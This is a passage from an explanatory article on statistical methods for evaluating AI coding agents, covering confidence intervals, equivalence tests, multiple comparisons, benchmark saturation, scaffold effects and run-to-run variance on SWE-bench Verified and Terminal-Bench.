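The first term measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this model, and the second measures how much its result on a given task varies by chance. With one attempt per task, the two terms add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the average of the *p*ᵢ, which gives the first formula again. More attempts at each task shrink only the second term.

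Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes running Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has 66 tasks, with three attempts at each task. The firm averages the attempts for each task and then averages across tasks. Suppose a model scores 60% on such a test and 65% of the variance lies between tasks. The total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, of which 0.156 lies between tasks and 0.084 within them.

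| Attempts per task | Standard error for similar tasks in general | Standard error for these 66 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 4.9 | 0 |

The right-hand column shows how much a model's score would vary if it took the same test again. With three attempts per task, its average would typically land about 2.1 points from its long-run score on those tasks. The uncertainty is larger, at 5.3 points, when using the score to estimate how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, because another set of 66 tasks might be easier or harder.

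*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to Executive Gov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions.

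The narrower figure is the right one when only the tasks in the test matter. Wang's example is a driving-theory test with public questions, where the candidate only has to answer those questions. A buyer of a coding model rarely cares about 66 particular tasks, so Wang criticises the original Terminal-Bench paper for computing its confidence intervals only from variation between runs. The wider figure also has limits, because the imaginary pool contains only tasks like the ones in the test.

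Three attempts at one task give little information about any other task, so 66 tasks with three attempts each are not 198 independent results. Counting them that way is a common mistake, and it would give a standard error of 3.5 points instead of the correct 5.3.

Miller also warns against reducing randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its outputs are. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across them. At a temperature of zero it always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes exactly 0 or 1. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one attempt stays the same, but further attempts can no longer reduce it.

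Repeated attempts are much more useful for comparing two models than for measuring one. For the gap, Var(*p*ᵢ) is replaced by the variance of the difference between the two models' chances of success on each task, which is small if the same tasks are hard for both. The random variation between attempts at the same task does not cancel, because it is independent for each model, but repeated attempts reduce it. If both models match the example above and their chances of success have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks, the standard error of the gap is 5.5 points with one attempt per task, 3.6 with three and 2.2 with an unlimited number. Going from one attempt to three cuts the error by a third, compared with an eighth for a single model's score.

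Wang's measurements suggest that this is usual. For most pairs of models, luck within tasks contributed more to the error of the gap than the choice of tasks did. In an extreme case, which compared two training runs that started from the same model, the choice of SWE-bench Verified tasks contributed only about a sixth as much as luck did. Leading models from different companies probably differ more than those two, so averaging repeated runs would help less when comparing them. Experiments are needed to measure how much real coding scores vary between runs.

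### Tasks that come from the same project

The formulas so far treat the tasks as independent draws, which is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified. By Willison's count, 231 of its 500 tasks come from Django, 75 from SymPy, 44 from Sphinx and only one from Flask. A model that knows Django well gains on many tasks at once, so the 231 Django tasks provide less information about general programming skill than 231 tasks from unrelated projects would.

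Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If a sample has *m* tasks from each source, the variance of the average grows by the factor

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the share of the variance in results that lies between sources. If *ρ* is 0, the grouping makes no difference. If it is 1, all the tasks from one source count as a single task. The standard error grows by the square root of the factor. Miller uses an equivalent method that works directly on the results, adding to the squared standard error the products of the deviations for every pair of tasks from the same source, divided by *n*². On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this correction made the standard error about three times as large.

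Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated *ρ* for 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The median was 0.034, or 0.012 after adjusting for task difficulty. Even a *ρ* this small matters when one source is so large. When sources differ in size, *m* is the average source size weighted by each source's number of tasks, which is 129 tasks for Verified. With *ρ* = 0.034, the variance grows by a factor of about 5.4, and the interval for a score of 80% widens from ±3.5 to about ±8 points. With *ρ* = 0.012, it would be about ±5.6.

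These wider intervals apply to claims about Python projects in general, of which the benchmark's twelve are a small sample. They aren't needed for claims about future tasks from the same twelve projects in the same proportions. The interval for the gap between two models probably needs less widening than the interval for a single score, because a project that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. How much it needs depends on whether one model's advantage is concentrated in a few projects.

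The correction is hard to estimate from only a few sources. Qiu drew samples of 40 tasks from Verified and computed 95% intervals by resampling whole projects. The intervals contained the submission's score on the full benchmark 91% of the time with eight projects in the sample, 53% with two, and 0% with one, since a single project offers no information about differences between projects. Qiu raised this to between 94% and 95% by taking *ρ* from earlier submissions to the same benchmark, and as few as three submissions worked nearly as well as ten. But *ρ* varied widely between submissions, so this method works for a typical model and may fail for an unusual one.

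### Tests with few tasks

The interval of ±1.96 standard errors depends on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to how Miller relies on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In their simulations with 100 tasks, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

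The failure is easiest to see at the extremes. If a model solves 20 tasks out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. With *z* = 1.96, it runs from the lower to the upper value of

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

This gives 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, which is far more sensible. They also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from an assumption about which success rates are plausible and update it with the results. For small paired or grouped samples, these were the only intervals in their simulations that came close to the intended 95%.

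How much the objection matters depends on the score. The simulations let the true rate fall anywhere between 0 and 100%, including the extremes where the simple formula does worst. For a model that solves 40 of 66 tasks, the simple interval is 48.8% to 72.4% and the Wilson interval is 48.5% to 71.5%. On a test of that size, ignoring sampling error would do far more harm than using the simple formula. The Wilson interval is clearly better near 0 or 100%, where scores on many benchmarks fall when the benchmark is new or nearly solved. For two models that disagree on only a handful of tasks, the exact version of McNemar's test does not rely on a bell-curve approximation.

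### "Not significantly different" does not mean equal

The difference between A's 80% and B's 78% is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the two models are equally good. The interval for A's lead runs from −0.8 to +4.8 points, so A could easily be four points better. On a small enough test, almost any two models would show no significant difference.

To support a claim that two models are equal, researchers have to choose a margin in advance, the largest gap they would consider unimportant, and then show that the true gap is smaller. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) recommends the standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST). One test must reject the hypothesis that model A is better by at least the margin, and the other must reject the hypothesis that model B is better by that much. At the 5% level, both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence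 interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

The 90% interval for the gap between A and B is 2 ± 2.3 points, or −0.3 to +4.3. With an equivalence margin of two points, the models have not been shown either to be equivalent or to differ. With a margin of five points, they would count as equivalent. The margin has to be chosen before seeing the results, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can make nearly any pair count as equivalent.

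If the true gap is zero and *M* is the margin, the number of tasks needed for 80% power is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *d* / *M*².

For a two-point margin and 10% disagreement, that comes to about 2,140 tasks. Singh's formula uses 0.84 instead of 1.282 and would give about 1,550. That is too few because both tests have to succeed, and with 1,550 tasks both would succeed only about 60% of the time. If the true gap is not zero, even more tasks are needed.

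Singh's data also show that models with nearly tied scores can succeed on different questions. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, but only the first version was right on 9.1% of the problems, and only the second was right on 8.5%. In a larger collection of published results, a compressed model and its original had exactly equal scores in 145 comparisons, but succeeded on different questions in 128 of them. So even a proven tie in total scores doesn't establish that two models are interchangeable on a particular job.

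The opposite mistake is to treat a statistically significant difference as an important one. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared each model's results in the two languages. Four models showed a significant difference on McNemar's test, but none of the gaps exceeded 4.8 points, and all passed an equivalence test with a margin of ten points. That margin may be reasonable for comparing languages, but applied to leading coding models, it would classify many real improvements as equivalent scores. Wang also points out that enough repeated attempts can make a difference of any size significant, so researchers need a separate standard for how large a gap must be to matter.

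### Comparing many pairs

At a 5% significance level, about one in twenty comparisons between equally good models will show a significant gap by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, we would expect about two such gaps, and the chance of at least one would be roughly 60%. Someone who searches a leaderboard for significant gaps is therefore likely to find one even if the models are equally good.

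The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, a gap is significant only if its p-value is below 0.0011, which means a gap of about 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. For models that disagree on 10% of 500 tasks, the smallest significant gap rises from 2.8 to 4.6 points. Holm's method is a little less strict but limits the chance of any false positive to the same 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next smallest with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

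The number of comparisons to correct for depends on the question. A firm that chose two models before it saw any results makes one comparison and needs no correction. Someone who tests only neighbouring ranks among ten models makes nine. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, reanalysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

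### The top score is probably too high

The top score among many models is biased upward, just as one model's best score across several settings is, because part of the top model's lead is usually due to luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose that *J* models are equally good and that every pair has the same standard error for its gap. On average the winner's score then exceeds its true rate by

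*e*(*J*) × SE(gap) / √2,

where *e*(*J*) is the average of the largest of *J* random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. With a paired standard error of 1.4 points, SE(gap)/√2 is almost exactly one point, so the winner among ten equal models would score about 1.5 points too high. If one model is far better than the rest, the effect nearly vanishes, because that model doesn't need luck to come first.

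Real leaderboards fall between these extremes. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the excess with a modified bootstrap. They draw 268 tasks at random from a 500-task test, allowing repeats, and rank all the models again on that sample. They then record how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full test. They repeat this 5,000 times, average the results and scale the average down to the noise level of 500 tasks. The samples are smaller than the full test because, in samples of the same size, small accidental gaps in the original scores would look like real differences in ability. Smaller samples are noisy enough to swamp those gaps.

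For two models that shared the lead on SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, the estimated excess was 0.9 points, larger than seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025. The mathematical argument for the method assumes groups of exactly equal models, which real models surely are not, so Xu and colleagues also tested the method on real data. They picked the winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scored that model again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score across 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73. An evaluator with enough tasks can avoid the problem by choosing the best model on one set of tasks and scoring it on a separate set.

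## Reanalyses of published leaderboards

Several research groups have applied statistics of this kind to published leaderboards without running any models. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, they could almost never distinguish a leading system from the one ranked just below it. Whether a benchmark counted as saturated depended heavily on how the researchers measured saturation.

### An index of saturation

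Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common saturation is. They studied 60 text-based benchmarks, including SWE-bench, HumanEval and two versions of Terminal-Bench. For each one they took the scores of the top five models and compared the gap between first and fifth with its standard error. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores and *N* is the effective number of tasks, then

SE(gap) = √([*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *N*),

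*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE(gap),

index = exp(−*R*²).

The index is 1 if all five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues classify an index of at least 0.7 as high and at least 0.9 as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

For *N* in the formula, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of tasks, *n*^0.5, where an ordinary standard error would use *n* itself. A test with 500 tasks therefore counts as having about 22, and a test with 10,000 counts as having 100. Their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they worried that the largest benchmarks would have such small standard errors that those benchmarks would look unsaturated regardless of how the models performed.

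This choice can determine the conclusion. Claude Opus 4.5 led the SWE-bench maintainers' February 2026 comparison with 76.8%. Suppose the fifth-best model scored 75.0% on the same 500 tasks.

| Effective number of tasks | Standard error of the gap | *R* | Index | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.4 (*n*^0.5) | 12.8 points | 0.14 | 0.98 | Very high |
| 500 (*n*) | 2.7 points | 0.67 | 0.64 | Moderate |

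For the index to fall below 0.7, the top five scores would have to span almost eight points with 22.4 effective tasks, but only 1.6 points with all 500.

Treating 500 tasks as 22 has no basis in sampling theory. Even with Qiu's median estimate of how similar tasks from the same project are, SWE-bench Verified has the equivalent of about 93 independent tasks. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although the models attempted the same tasks. With Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the standard error would be about 1.9 points and the index 0.40.

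Akhtar and colleagues work through five benchmarks in detail, so we can recalculate their indices with every task counted.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap from first to fifth | Published index | Index with every task counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.001 |
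| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.001 |

The published index classes LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, as saturated, but by the ordinary formula its 3.9-point gap is 2.9 standard errors, which is statistically significant.

The bands also fit poorly with the paper's significance test, which treats the first and fifth models as statistically similar whenever *R* is at most 1.96, equivalent to an index of 0.02 or more. Humanity's Last Exam has an *R* of 1.23, so its first and fifth models would count as similar, yet the paper says the benchmark keeps strong power to discriminate. That is probably right, since the gap is 8.7 ordinary standard errors, but the paper's own standard error doesn't support it.

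### What the count of 29 depends on

Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices affected the results. Using the full number of tasks hardly changed the order of the benchmarks (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band, out of five. When the top three models were used instead of the top five, 48.3% stayed in the same band. They argue that the underlying signal is stable because most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring band.

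This defends the ranking well but the count only weakly. A larger *N* can only lower the index, so every benchmark that changed band when they used the full number of tasks moved to a lower one. With the full number, fewer than 29 benchmarks would have reached 0.7. "Nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" is true of one version of the index, but it is not an established fact about benchmarks in general.

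Saturation also requires top scores near the ceiling, but for most benchmarks the ceiling is unknown. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition. Their index therefore measures only clustering and can't be used to distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but its top models scored only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation.

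Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to several kinds of task. Mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks had a high index and top scores well below the maximum. A test can therefore have a high index whether models have solved it or are stuck on it. In slides for their conference talk, Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of a test on which progress stalled and later resumed.

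### Age, size and secrecy

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for properties associated with a high index. They found that 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous 24 months were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. This trend was not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that included the other properties. Popularity, measured by citations, had no significant association with saturation after they controlled for age.

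Test size was the other consistent predictor, and larger tests had a lower index. The paper concludes that designers should write more tasks. This is sound advice, but part of the result follows from how the index is calculated. If two tests have the same scores and one has sixteen times as many tasks, its *R* is twice as large. An index of 0.78 on the smaller test would be 0.37 on the larger one, even if the models behaved the same way on both.

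They found no meaningful difference between public tests and tests whose questions are private, and their slides list the protective effect of private tests among the myths they had disproved. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 15% to 85%. Private tests could be much more durable than public ones, or much less, and this sample is too small to show which. Tests are also usually kept private to stop models from learning the answers, and that could work even if the leading models still scored close together.

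### Neighbouring ranks on Terminal-Bench 2.0

A reanalysis of the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 results examined which of 26 agents (models together with their scaffolds) could be distinguished from one another. Each agent had attempted the 89 tasks, usually at least five times per task.

The analyst bootstrapped by resampling whole tasks, keeping all the attempts at each task together. Treating all 52,104 attempts as independent would have made the confidence intervals half as wide.

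Of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, 24 had gaps that chance could explain. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%. Among all 325 possible pairs, only 23%, or about 75, had gaps that chance could explain. For this second count, the analyst used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false positives among the gaps declared significant to 5%. The leaderboard can therefore be used to tell strong agents from weak ones, but its exact order means little.

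The analyst called the 75 inseparable pairs "statistically equivalent", but "undecided" would be a better word. The tests did not detect differences, which is not evidence of equivalence without an equivalence margin, and the analysis did not set one. If the standard error of a gap is 4 points, which is plausible for 89 tasks with several attempts each, the 90% interval for the gap between two agents with the same score would be ±6.6 points, so even those agents would not count as equivalent with a margin of five points.

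Faulty tasks add to the uncertainty. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks. Most of the agents the maintainers compared on both versions improved, and the largest gain was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold. The earlier ranking may have depended partly on how well agents coped with the faulty tasks.

### SWE-bench Verified, task by task

A total score doesn't show which tasks a system solved. The SWE-bench maintainers publish task-by-task results for every submission to their leaderboard, and Stanford's AIMS lab has arranged those for SWE-bench Verified as a matrix of 134 systems by 500 tasks. Each cell is 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.

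The lab fits a Rasch model to this matrix. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, describe it as the simplest model in item response theory, the branch of statistics used to design school and university tests. The model uses the logistic curve from the discussion of log-odds, but gives each task its own difficulty. A system with ability 1.5 would solve a task of difficulty −1 about 92% of the time, one of difficulty 1.5 half the time, and one of difficulty 3 about 18% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best account for the recorded successes and failures.

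Stanford's lab fitted the model to 80% of the cells and used it to predict the rest. For a random pair of one success and one failure from the held-out cells, the model gives the success the higher probability 94% of the time. One number per system and one per task are thus enough to predict most results. Many of those predictions are easy, though, because the systems range from one that solved 2 tasks to two that solved 396.

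The Rasch model is less useful for deciding whether tied systems have different strengths, because it assumes that they don't. If two systems attempt the same tasks and solve the same number, the model gives them the same ability, whichever tasks they solved. It also rates a task with broken tests as very hard. More generally, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that the model's difficulty estimates may reflect how strict a task's grading is, or whether the task is feasible at all.

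*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses the same kind of data to count the tasks that distinguish between systems in a group, meaning that at least one system solves the task and at least one fails it. Across all 134 systems, 94% of the tasks meet this definition. Among the top ten, only 33% do, because all ten solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51. Only the other 164 tasks affect their order. Stanford's page lists the benchmark as not saturated, which is reasonable for all 134 systems but misleading for the top ten.

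Liu and colleagues then ran the exact version of McNemar's test on neighbouring pairs.

| Part of SWE-bench | Tasks | Systems compared | Range of their scores | Neighbouring pairs separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | Top 30 | 8.8 points | 0 of 29 |
| Full test set | 2,294 | All 24 | 52.4 points | 14 of 23 |

The median gap between systems ranked next to each other was one task on Verified and 42 tasks on the full test set. The gap is larger on the full test set because it has more tasks and the systems' scores cover a wider range.

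Systems further apart are easier to separate. Of the 435 pairs in the Verified top thirty, 194 differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and 41 after it. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, applied a stricter rule to the top ten, requiring a 95% interval that excludes zero and a gap of at least two points. Of the 45 pairs, 39 failed this test. The result for one more pair depended on how much weight each repository received. Huang could not separate any pair after widening the intervals to account for all 45 comparisons at once.

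Dropping the tasks that every leader solves spreads the scores out but adds no information about which model is better. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty systems on the 209 tasks that distinguished the top twenty, the range of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. A paired test still separated no neighbouring systems, because it already ignores the tasks on which two systems agree. Terminal-Bench's removal of saturated tasks for version 4.0 would have had the same effect. New tasks help only if the models disagree on them and one model wins most of the disagreements.

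The convergence that Liu and colleagues describe was also temporary. Their submissions date from 2023 to 2025, and the best of them scored 79.2%. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged 96.0%, which means it failed about 20 tasks. Even if all 20 were among the 51 that none of the top ten had solved, it must have solved the other 31. Leaked solutions may have helped, but the earlier scores clustered below the highest score a model could reach.

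### How far tied systems solve different tasks

The two systems that shared the lead on Verified each solved 396 tasks, including 378 that both solved and 18 that the other failed. Older systems with lower scores overlapped less. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) compared OpenHands, which solved 265 tasks, with Tools Claude, which used the same underlying model and solved 245.

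| Pair on SWE-bench Verified | Difference in tasks solved | Tasks solved by only one of the two |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands and Tools Claude | 20 | 100 (20%) |
| Typical neighbours in the top thirty | 1 | 61 (12%) |
| The two joint leaders | 0 | 36 (7%) |

Some of the decline is unavoidable, since two systems that each solve nearly every task have few tasks on which their results can differ. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues calculated what share of the weaker system's solved tasks the stronger one also solved. Among the 16 systems that solved at least 370 tasks, the median share was 93.5%. It would have been about 77% if each system's successes had been spread randomly across the tasks.

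They conclude that the leading systems' solutions are nested, meaning that the weaker system solves almost only tasks that the stronger one also solves. This overstates the overlap between near-tied systems. Neighbours on the leaderboard typically differ by one task in total but disagree on 61, so each solves about 30 that the other fails. Overlap above chance is also easy to reach, because some tasks are easier for every system. Even systems built in quite different ways would overlap more than random sets do.

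It is just as hard to show that the disagreements reflect different strengths. Suppose two identical systems always solve 350 of the tasks, always fail 50, and have an even chance of solving each of the other 100. On average they would disagree on 50 tasks through luck alone. The leaderboard has one run per submission, so Liu and colleagues could not separate luck from real specialisation, and disagreements on 36 or 61 tasks could come from either. These data give a firm choosing between the joint leaders no good evidence that one would suit its work better.

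### Models, scaffolds and what a rank compares

A leaderboard ranks combinations of model and scaffold, but people often read it as a ranking of models alone. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 reanalysis also reported how much one model's scores varied between scaffolds.

| Model | Scaffolds | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 8 points |
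| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3 | 6 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 points |

The analyst concluded that choosing a good scaffold matters more than choosing between the top two agents. The ranges for the first two models are large, but a range from best to worst will nearly always exceed a gap between neighbours. If a gap has a standard error of 4 points, four equally good scaffolds would show a range of nearly 6 points by chance, so the figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Coder may be mostly noise. The data also had only one model per scaffold, so the analyst could not measure how much the choice of model matters when the scaffold stays the same.

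Liu and colleagues compared how much SWE-bench Verified scores varied by scaffold and by model. The median range was 15.6 points for models that appeared with at least two scaffolds and 12.0 points for scaffolds that appeared with several models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range more than three times the spread of the top thirty.

No single correction would remove the scaffold's effect. Ge and colleagues combine several benchmarks using a Rasch model that treats an agent's ability as the sum of the model's ability and the scaffold's ability. This assumes that a good scaffold helps every model equally. Liu and colleagues found exceptions, including two scaffolds that ranked in one order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in the opposite order with GPT-4o. The sum may still predict most results well, but it is unreliable for settling near-ties.

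Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how reliable rankings are on 22 agent benchmarks. They measured reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from the differences a ranking is supposed to capture. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete systems (a model and its scaffold), and between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models.

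More tasks would do little to close that gap. If *V* is the variance between models, *W* is the variance in how well particular models suit particular scaffolds, and *S* is the number of scaffolds, then with unlimited tasks the reliability of a model ranking approaches

*V* / (*V* + *W*/*S*).

If *V* and *W* are equal and there are two scaffolds, the limit is 0.67. Hardy and colleagues calculate that adding any number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings they studied by at most 0.097, because most of the benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds.

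The high reliability for complete systems is consistent with the finding that neighbours are inseparable, because reliability depends on how much the systems differ. Liu and colleagues calculated a related measure for SWE-bench Verified and got 0.994 for all 134 systems but only 0.475 for the top ten. A test can therefore rank a varied group of systems almost perfectly even when the order of the top few is largely due to chance.

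Published scores also can't show how much of a difference between scaffolds is due to the scaffolds themselves, because teams choose their own models, put in different amounts of work and submit at different times. Three submissions that listed the same scaffold and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, a range of 23 percentage points.

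## Experiments that rerun the same model or change its test conditions

Rerunning a model on the same tasks shows how much its score varies by chance, which a leaderboard with one run per entry cannot show. On SWE-bench Verified, scores from repeated runs typically differ by a point or two. Changing the scaffold, the memory or the time limit can shift a score much more and even reverse the order of two models.

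### Ten runs of each agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three openly available models on all 500 Verified tasks. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is Qwen3-32B with further training for coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, its recommended setting and zero. The researchers ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between runs, which is how far a run typically falls from the average.

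| Model | nano-agent, usual temperature | R2E-Gym, usual temperature | nano-agent, temperature 0 | R2E-Gym, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Two runs picked at random would usually be closer. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, they would differ by 1.7 points on average, by at least two points about one time in three, and by at least three points about one time in six. These odds support Bjarnason and colleagues' warning that a gain of two or three points between single runs may be noise.

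Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores any steadier, although in theory it should make a model repeat its output exactly. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points in three of the six combinations at that setting. The computers that run large models handle many requests at once and split the arithmetic between chips, which changes how numbers are rounded. A small rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Zero temperature also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent by 11 points.

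The current leaders' scores should vary less on this test, because luck could affect their results on only a few tasks. If a model averages 95% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed about one point, and the standard deviation of a five-run average is below half a point. The leaders' scores still vary on harder tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview's scores ranged from 56.4% to 61.4% over five trials on SWE-bench Multimodal, whose issues include screenshots.

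An older paper, *SWE-agent* (2024), reports six runs of GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks, with scores from 17.33% to 18.67% and a standard deviation of 0.49 points. But GPT-4 solved 17.94% of tasks on one attempt and 23.89% at least once in two attempts, which implies that two runs gave different results on about 12% of the tasks. With that much variation, the standard deviation should have been about 1.4 points, so the six scores were probably close together by luck.

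### How a small difference grows

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it. Once two runs differ by a single token, the model may issue different commands in each, get different results back from the scaffold, and base its next decision on those results.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced this process in one Django task, which was to add a way to loop over the pages of a `Paginator` object. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. It then proposed to search for the `Paginator` class in the first run and to check the Django source code in the second. In the first run, it went straight to a single file, inserted the new method in the wrong place and caused a syntax error. In the second, it searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the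 task.

The runs almost always diverged this early. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. Most such differences don't change the result, though. Devstral-2 in nano-agent solved 49.1% of the tasks on all five attempts and 23.8% on none, so about 73% of tasks had the same result every time. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify the variation, which is plausible, but they did not test it. A longer task also gives the model more chances to correct a mistake, which could offset this effect.

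Even so, two runs of the same agent can differ on about as many tasks as two rival systems do. Devstral-2's standard deviation of 1.1 points in nano-agent implies that two of its runs get different results on about 60 of the 500 tasks, while typical neighbours in the leaderboard's top thirty differ on 61. Those systems score higher, though, and may well vary less from run to run.

### How many runs a comparison needs

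Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task, with the number chosen in advance from the size of the difference that matters. If *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *Δ* is the true gap between two agents on these tasks, an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level requires

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × *σ* / *Δ*)²

runs of each agent. With *σ* at 1.5 points, a two-point gap takes nine runs of each and a one-point gap takes 36. The one-point comparison would need 36,000 attempts at SWE-bench tasks, which few academic groups could afford. For two models near 96%, where *σ* is at most 0.9, about 13 runs each would do.

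They also recommend reporting pass@*k* (the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds) and pass^*k* (the probability that all *k* succeed) alongside pass@1. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. A user who can check several patches and keep a good one would care most about pass@5, while someone who lets the agent work unsupervised needs a high pass^5. Two models with the same pass@1 can differ on the other two figures.

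All these run counts concern luck on the same 500 tasks, not the uncertainty about other tasks.

### Errors that more runs do not remove

Repetition reduces random error, which raises a score on one run and lowers it on another. Systematic error shifts the score in the same direction every time. If the test setup shifts a score by *b* points, the typical error of an average over *K* runs is

√(*b*² + *σ*² / *K*).

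With *b* = 2 and *σ* = 1.5, the error is 2.5 points after one run and 2.1 after five, and it never falls below 2 however many runs are added. Extra runs can even mislead. Suppose two models are equally good, but the setup lowers one model's score by two points. After 25 runs of each, the standard error of the gap is only 0.4 points, so the false lead looks highly significant.

The scaffolds in the randomness experiment had a far larger effect than that. In R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview were practically tied, at 34.9% and 34.4%. In nano-agent, Devstral-2 led by 32 points. Ten runs made both results precise, so more runs would not remove the difference between them. One possible reason for it is that R2E-Gym allowed at most 100 tool calls per task, while nano-agent allowed 500. At temperature zero, Devstral-2 solved about 60% of the tasks at least once in five attempts in R2E-Gym,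 close to its single-attempt score in nano-agent, so it was apparently able to solve many of the tasks it usually failed in R2E-Gym.

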